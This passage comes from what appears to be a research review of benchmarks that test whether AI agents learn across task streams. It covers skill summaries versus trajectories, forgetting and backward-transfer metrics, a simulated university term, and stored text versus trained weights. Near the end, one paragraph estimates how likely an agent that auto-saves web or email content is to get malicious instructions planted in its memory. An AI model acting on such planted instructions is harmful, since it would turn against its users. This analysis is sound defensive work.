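In ContinualSkillBench, an agent with a skill library also keeps its history, so the library might have added little because the history already contained the same information. EmbodiedCLBench compares the two more directly, because its skill summary replaces the trajectories. The table shows success rates on the 100 advanced tasks.

| Harness | Model | Zero-shot | Trajectories | Summary |
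|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 8% | 44% | 33% |
| Hermes | GPT-5.6-Terra | 11% | 16% | 34% |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 5% | 35% | 38% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6-Terra | 12% | 39% | 22% |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 34% | 33% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6-Terra | 11% | 52% | 26% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6-Terra | 9% | 31% | 25% |

Trajectories did better in five of the eight pairings, with an average of 35% compared with 30% for summaries. Only three of the differences are statistically significant, all for GPT-5.6-Terra. It did much better with trajectories in Codex and OpenClaw, and much better with a summary in Hermes.

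The Hermes result helps explain the smallest gain in the main experiment, where GPT-5.6-Terra gained only 5 points from trajectories. It gained 23 points from its own summary of the same basic tasks, so it clearly learned something useful from them. The problem was probably how this pairing handled the full trajectories.

In the error analysis, summaries changed Qwen3.8-Flash's choices less than trajectories did in every harness, but the model's average success rate was almost the same with either, at 34% and 35%. Huang and colleagues suggest that summaries lead to smaller but more focused changes.

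The better form may also depend on how strict the grading is. In ContinualSkillBench, adding a skill library raised exact-match scores in five of the six combinations and left the sixth unchanged. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, agents scored higher without the library in five of the six. Guan and colleagues conclude that skills help with fixed procedures and strict formats but can make an agent stick to old patterns when a task is open-ended. That is plausible, but the exact-match advantage is small, at seven more passes out of 158, judging by the fractions.

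An agent can also keep all its trajectories but retrieve only the parts that seem relevant. With Claude Opus 4.7 in healthcare, this gave a raw reward of 0.574, compared with 0.631 for the skill library and 0.658 for the full history. In an online discussion of the paper, Guan and colleagues describe retrieval's weak performance as a preliminary result.

Summaries have a clearer advantage in cost. Li and colleagues compared skills and lessons with the full history of the same practice sessions. Agents succeeded 30.2% of the time with the skills and lessons and 29.8% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 6 percentage points, so neither form was clearly better. But an attempt cost $5.73 with the skills and lessons and $12.20 with the full history. An attempt without any experience cost $4.06.

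How much a summary helps depends on the model that writes it. In the robot experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.2% of the time without experience and 2.5% with its own skills and lessons, but 12.0% with those written by GPT-6 Astra. Sol could use good advice but could not write it. ContinualSkillBench shows a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex (384 versus 205) but used them less often. Many of its skills were too specific to help with later tasks.

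To compare the two forms fairly, researchers need to keep the experience the same and change only its form. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a design that fixes the chosen trajectory and varies its representation. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs of the same task with no experience, with earlier workflows, and with those workflows condensed into a skill. It also varies how many of the earlier attempts succeeded.

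Separating experience by content would help answer the question about rules. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model for one surprising finding from a trajectory, such as something it must do before an action will work, and stores step-by-step procedures separately. An experimenter could give one agent only the findings and another only the procedures, and compare their results on harder tasks.

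### How earlier work changes the start, the search and the result

Final scores don't show when in a task the earlier work helped. On the machine-learning tasks of Qin and colleagues, which do not necessarily get harder, all five agents reached their first working solution sooner when stateful. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 7.7 instead of 16.3. The first solution was also better for four of the five, by 1 to 7 points on a 100-point scale.

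The earlier work did not help the agents improve on that first solution. Four of the five agents produced fewer valid solutions than their stateless versions. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of the first solution's timing and quality, keeping earlier work became a slight disadvantage for every agent.

By the end, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly outperformed its stateless version, by an average of 7.6 points. Most of that gain came from two of the nine task groups. The other four agents finished within one point of theirs.

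The agents may have benefited from general habits as much as from knowledge of the particular problem. On a series of energy-forecasting tasks, Qin and colleagues gave agents written notes containing either matching insights or shuffled ones, which came from an unrelated series. Compared with no notes, matching notes improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's final results by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0, while shuffled notes improved them by 14.9 and 4.8.

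Something not specific to the energy tasks therefore helped these two models, perhaps good forecasting practice or just knowing how to submit a valid solution. The test covered only four tasks per model, and matching notes barely changed the final results of the other two models.

Notes worked well when an agent treated them as ideas to test. On a solar-power task, one agent read in its notes that earlier data had followed a regular cycle. It checked the new data, found that the old cycle length of 96 readings did not fit, and used 288 instead. Its first forecast had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated notes.

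Notes can also stop an agent from exploring. On another energy task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had notes that seemed to describe the same dataset and recommended one kind of model. It produced a working forecast in 9 minutes instead of 21, but it kept to that kind of model and ended with a larger error than it did with unrelated notes (0.588 versus 0.543). Asawa and colleagues likewise found that agents often rely too heavily on what they have just observed.

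Claude Opus 5 applied a sensible rule too strictly. After running out of time on one task without submitting anything, it adopted a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes before trying to improve it. On a later task it submitted on time but produced only two valid solutions, while its stateless version produced eight and scored higher (0.998 compared with 0.978). Competition for the computer's resources may have contributed to the difference. A rule like this would probably lower scores more on a harder task, where the first workable solution is less likely to be a good one.

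## What do these tests show about lifelong learning?

Most of these tests measure whether experience with earlier tasks helps an agent with later ones, which is only one part of lifelong learning. Fewer tests check whether agents keep old abilities or drop outdated beliefs, and agents often do badly on these. There is hardly any evidence on whether agents keep improving over thousands of tasks.

Two more benchmarks cover some of what the other tests miss. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SeqMem-Eval, which retests agents on old tasks as their stored experience grows. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced StuLife, a simulated university term.

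| Demand of lifelong learning | What a test has to do | Tests that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Use old experience on new tasks | Compare agents with and without that experience | EmbodiedCLBench, Continual Learning Bench and most others |
| Keep old abilities | Retest old tasks after new ones | SeqMem-Eval, PATH-Bench, the LifeMem experiments |
| Drop outdated beliefs | Change a fact partway through the stream | The database stream in Continual Learning Bench |
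| Improve over a long span | Compare gains early and late in a long stream | StuLife and Continual Learning Exam have long streams but do not make this comparison |
| Choose what to keep | Give agents the same tasks but different ways of storing them | PATH-Bench, StuLife, SeqMem-Eval |

EmbodiedCLBench measures only forward transfer, because Huang and colleagues do not retest agents on the easy tasks after the hard one. A retest would be informative because agents failed about half of the easy tasks at first, so their success rate could rise or fall once the prompt included the record of a hard task.

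### Do agents keep what they have learned?

An agent with fixed weights can still lose an ability if its harness overwrites a useful note, buries it under newer ones, or retrieves a worse one.

SeqMem-Eval measures this by giving an agent a stream of tasks, updating its store after each one, and retesting it on old tasks later. Let M(i) be the store when the agent first attempts task i, and let A(i, M) be 1 if it solves task i with store M and 0 if it doesn't. After t more updates,

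backward transfer = average over i of [A(i, M(i+t)) − A(i, M(i))]

forgetting = average over i of [best result on task i so far − A(i, M(i+t))]

Suppose an agent fails a coding problem, solves it on a retest ten tasks later, and fails it again 50 tasks after the first attempt. Backward transfer for this problem over the 50 tasks is 0 because the first and last results are the same, but forgetting is 1 because the agent had solved the problem in between.

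Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of storing experience, using tasks in coding, mathematics, science and a simulated home. At first, later experience often helped the small model Qwen3-8B with earlier tasks, but the benefit did not reliably grow as experience accumulated. Forgetting generally increased with the number of updates.

Some of that increase would probably occur even if agents forgot nothing. Suppose an agent always has a 70% chance of solving a task. It will succeed at least once in two attempts 91% of the time, so the formula gives 21 points of forgetting (91 − 70). With four attempts, it gives 29. Longer spans include more retests, so chance alone can make measured forgetting rise. Retesting the agent equally often with an unchanging store would measure this chance effect so that it could be subtracted. Backward transfer avoids the problem because chance gains and losses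 cancel out on average.

Dong and colleagues also retested agents on a task immediately after storing its record and feedback. Success often rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. The coding problems left little room to improve, since Qwen3-8B solved 82% of them without stored experience. But it solved only 50% of the engineering questions, so a full store of solutions and feedback could have helped much more there.

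Good results during a stream did not always carry over to new tasks either. G-Memory, a system that organises experience as a graph, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 64.5% to 80.8% on a stream of software-interface tasks. On unseen tasks of the same kind, the agent scored 67.5% with the experience stored by the end of the stream and 67.8% without it.

Agents can get much worse at earlier tasks as they learn new ones. In simulated physical tasks, Qiu and colleagues found that agents using a method called AutoSkill scored 29 points lower on earlier tasks at the end of the task stream than just after learning them. Their final score was 12.4, only slightly above the 10.6 of an agent without stored experience. With LifeMem, scores on earlier tasks rose by almost 15 points, so learning more tasks did not inevitably cause a loss.

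An agent can forget little and still do poorly on old tasks. *Learning While Acting* (2026) compares methods that update a model's weights, and retests them on earlier database tasks after the whole stream of tasks. DAPO forgot only 4.2 points but succeeded on 60.4% of the old tasks, while LifeSkill forgot 10.4 points and succeeded on 70.8%. An agent that never learns anything has nothing to forget, so researchers should report how well agents do on old tasks as well as how much they forget. They currently report forgetting and transfer so differently that the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes the area as lacking standards.

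### What happens when circumstances change?

Continual Learning Bench changes the conditions during its streams, for example by switching to another poker opponent or reorganising a database. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split an agent's normalised gain into two parts:

stability = sum of gains on the first task in each phase / (N × room)

plasticity = sum of gains on all other tasks / (N × room)

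N is the number of tasks in the stream, and room is the maximum average reward minus the agent's average stateless reward. On the first task after a change, the agent can rely only on its older experience, but by later tasks in the phase it has also had feedback about the new conditions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues take this to mean that these systems learned mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost information after each switch.

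That interpretation may be too strong, because stability is small by construction. Suppose an agent gains 0.3 on every database question after the first. Only one of those 39 questions comes directly after the database changes, so stability makes up one thirty-ninth of the total gain, even though the agent gained as much on that question as on the others. Comparing the average gain on the two kinds of task would be fairer than comparing their sums.

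The published examples also don't fit the formula. In the radio stream, only three of the 90 scans come first in their phase, so stability could be at most about 4%. The paper reports stability scores of 13.5% and 9% for two systems on this stream, so those scores must come from a different calculation.

Stability in this sense also differs from keeping an old ability, because the agent is facing something new. The poker stream comes closer to testing retention, because a loose, aggressive opponent that the agent last played at hand 50 returns at hand 96. But most systems' poker gains were too small or uncertain for there to be much learning to retain.

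One agent's sales forecasts show how recent feedback can override older knowledge. After scoring 0.945, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent had seen several years of sales, but a change of only 0.009 in its overall score reversed its view of this product.

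Agents can also be too slow to revise their beliefs. The migration in the database stream tests this most directly. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The stream's total gain combines questions from before and after the migration. Calculating the gain separately for each period would show how much of an agent's knowledge carried over, and a negative gain just after the migration would suggest that old notes were hurting performance.

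Replacing a stored fact is easier than deleting it. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) includes tasks for what it calls selective forgetting, but *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that a system can pass this kind of test by revising or overwriting a fact without deleting anything. Revision is enough when an agent needs the current price of a product, but not when it must erase a customer's address.

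### A simulated university term

StuLife has 1,284 linked tasks. The agent attends eight courses, finds an adviser, joins clubs, reserves library seats and takes exams. For the overall score, StuGPA, the agent can earn up to 50 points for exams, 30 for attendance and 20 for campus life.

GPT-5 did best of the models tested, scoring 17.9 out of 100, while human students scored 85.2. On tasks that required older information, such as material from more than a week before, Grok 4 was the best model, succeeding 10.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the students.

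In this run, the models started each task with no history and could keep information only by saving it with tools such as a calendar and checking there later. This is close to a stateless baseline, so the large gap between models and people mainly shows how much the term depends on memory, and the figures do not show that agents learn badly.

Cai and colleagues then added memory to an older open model, Qwen3-235B.

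| What the agent had | Score out of 100 | Success on tasks needing old information |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 16.0 | 5.4% |
| Retrieval of old trajectories | 11.0 | 4.7% |
| MemGPT, which organises what it stores | 20.0 | 6.9% |
| Memory with advice on planning and skills | 21.1 | 9.4% |

The largest of these gains was only five points, and it came partly from the advice. But StuLife measures initiative as well as learning. Nearly half of its tasks require the agent to act unprompted, and agents often failed to start a task scheduled for 8:00 even when told the time. An agent with a perfect record of every lecture could still lose all 30 points for attendance.

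*Ask Only When Needed* (2026) reports a larger improvement on StuLife. Its agent, which learns when to consult stored experience, scored 19.3, compared with 6.3 for its baseline. The method improves the agent's policy as well as its stored experience, so the gain does not come from stored text alone.

An average over a long stream of tasks can't show whether an agent was still improving at the end. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which tests software that automatically improves agents, gives an example. It averages an agent's pass rates after initial optimisation, on transfer to new tasks, and after further optimisation. Two optimisers, GEPA and Meta Harness, had similar averages (66.0% and 64.6%), but GEPA had fitted the first set of tasks too closely, whereas Meta Harness transferred well and then stopped improving. StuLife and Continual Learning Exam would also be more informative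 if they reported results by stage, alongside stateless runs.

### Choosing what to keep

The StuLife results show that keeping more information does not always help an agent. Retrieving raw trajectories lowered the agent's score by five points, which Cai and colleagues attribute to irrelevant text in the prompt.

*PATH-Bench* also found that some agents with stored experience did worse than an agent without any, including agents that stored trajectories, managed their own memories or wrote skills. Agents that did not select among their experiences were the most prone to forgetting. But MemRL, which did select, still forgot a lot in tool-use tasks, apparently because it stored its experiences in a form that didn't suit those tasks.

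Comparisons of memory systems usually change several things at once, because the systems can differ in what they store, how they condense it and how they retrieve it. To test only how well agents choose what to keep, experimenters could give every agent the same records, let each keep only ten, and supply those ten in the same way before each later task. The baseline would be ten records chosen at random.

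### Is stored text memory or only a memo?

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that only adds to its notes is learning at all. *Continual Learning Exam* counts this as learning because its definition covers changes to an agent's stored state as well as to its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise treats forming, organising, retrieving and revising memories as what drives continual learning.

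The case for this view is that users deal with the whole agent. If an accounting agent stops confusing two tax codes after someone corrects it, the client has little reason to care whether the correction is stored in a file or in the weights. A file also has the advantage that people can read, correct or delete it.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept these advantages but argue that stored text differs from learning. They compare stored text to a diary, which helps its owner only if they consult it and find the right page, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere. An agent with fixed weights begins every session as the same model, so without its notes it is no more capable than on its first day.

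Two points weaken the diary comparison. A harness can place a short rule in every prompt, so the agent never has to search for it. Taking away an agent's notes is also much like restoring a trained model's old weights, because either way the system loses what it learned. Needing the notes therefore doesn't by itself make the learning less real.

Xu and colleagues have a stronger argument about new combinations. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each task combines two of them, which gives N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. An agent has stored the answers for n pairs. For any other pair, it has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and the argument assumes that it succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. Then

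accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

so to reach a target accuracy g, it needs

n ≥ N × (g − a)/(1 − a)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent gets 50% of the pairs it hasn't stored right and the target is 90% overall, it has to store at least 3,960 pairs. A suitable learner that updates its weights might need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the combining rule is, not on how many pairs exist.

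The minimum number of stored pairs depends on a. It falls to zero if the frozen model can infer the rule from a few examples and apply it correctly to 90% of new pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that written rules can generalise. Their comparison also assumes a learner well suited to the problem. A language model fine-tuned on the same examples might not learn the rule, and the fine-tuning could damage its other abilities.

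The evidence so far is mixed on whether agents do better when they retrieve past experience or when they are trained on it. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated environment, with its main analyses pre-registered, or committed to in advance. The agent that retrieved its experience succeeded 23 percentage points more often than one with the experience trained into its weights. In an exploratory comparison, adding retrieval to a model with identical weights raised success by 34 points. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which training an agent's reflections into its weights worked better than storing them as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. They acknowledge that nobody has settled the issue with leading models and equal computing budgets.

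Both sides expect a frozen agent to fall back to its starting level without its notes, so taking the notes away would not settle the dispute either. Their predictions would differ on how well the agent handles new combinations of concepts when nothing is taken away. Xu and colleagues propose comparing four agents built on the same model. One retrieves old records, one retrieves written rules, one trains its weights on its experience, and one combines retrieval with training. Each agent would be given the concepts separately and then have to combine them, and all four would have the same examples, computation and storage.

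If the agents with fixed weights consistently matched the trained agents, Xu and colleagues would consider their claim about performance false in that field. If the trained agents did better, and their lead grew with the number of possible combinations, it would be hard to argue that where experience is stored is only an engineering detail.

EmbodiedCLBench already has much of this design, but it would need an agent that trains on the easy trajectories instead of reading them. The result isn't easy to predict. A one-sentence note about looking, walking and operating would apply to almost any combination of objects, but even the best agent with trajectories in its prompt failed nearly half of the hard tasks.

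### Would the results hold in real work?

The agents in these tests work through short sequences of tasks. In the main household experiment, they have two earlier tasks to learn from, and the streams in Continual Learning Bench contain 12 to 120 tasks. A benchmark's total size can overstate how much related experience an agent gets. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists LifelongAgentBench at 1,396 samples, but these belong to three separate environments, so no agent builds up related experience across all of them.

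Short streams can miss problems that build up slowly. Xu and colleagues consider an agent that automatically saves material from websites, emails or documents, some of which may contain malicious instructions. If each contact has a probability p of planting one in the store, and nobody detects or deletes it, the chance of at least one after N contacts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p of encountering the problem at each contact is one in 1,000, the chance of encountering it at least once is about 4% after 40 contacts and 63% after 1,000. An agent could easily finish most current streams without encountering the problem, then encounter it within weeks of real use.

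Designers also choose related tasks so that there is something to learn. This helps detect learning, but an office assistant may get a travel booking, a legal question and a broken spreadsheet in one morning. Gains were often small in the AGENTCL streams that didn't guarantee useful earlier tasks. The larger gains elsewhere are therefore better evidence of what agents can learn from helpful experience than of what they would learn in an ordinary job. AgentMemoryBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, is closer to ordinary work because it mixes different kinds of task and includes users' personal preferences.

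The tests also usually give cleaner feedback than an agent would get at work. In the database stream, the agent learns straight away that an answer was wrong, whereas a real client might not notice the mistake for months. The patient-survival stream gives agents no scores between tasks, and seven of the 12 systems did worse there with experience than without it. The missing feedback may not be the cause, because this stream has other difficulties, such as studies that recruit unrepresentative patients.

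The models in these experiments become outdated within months. Continual Learning Bench tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and four months later Continual Learning Exam tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The SeqMem-Eval retests used Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5 had the best StuLife score in the default run. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but the methods for measuring forgetting and revision can be reused.

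Because models are replaced so quickly, an agent in use for several years would probably change models many times, but these tests keep the same model for the whole stream. A new model could use the old one's notes, as GPT-5.6 Sol could use GPT-6 Astra's in the EmbodiedEvo robot experiment, but lessons trained into the old model's weights would be harder to transfer. Old notes might also hold a new model back, for example by leading it to avoid a kind of task that was difficult only for its predecessor. Experimenters could measure this by replacing the model halfway through a stream and comparing the new model's results with and without the inherited notes.
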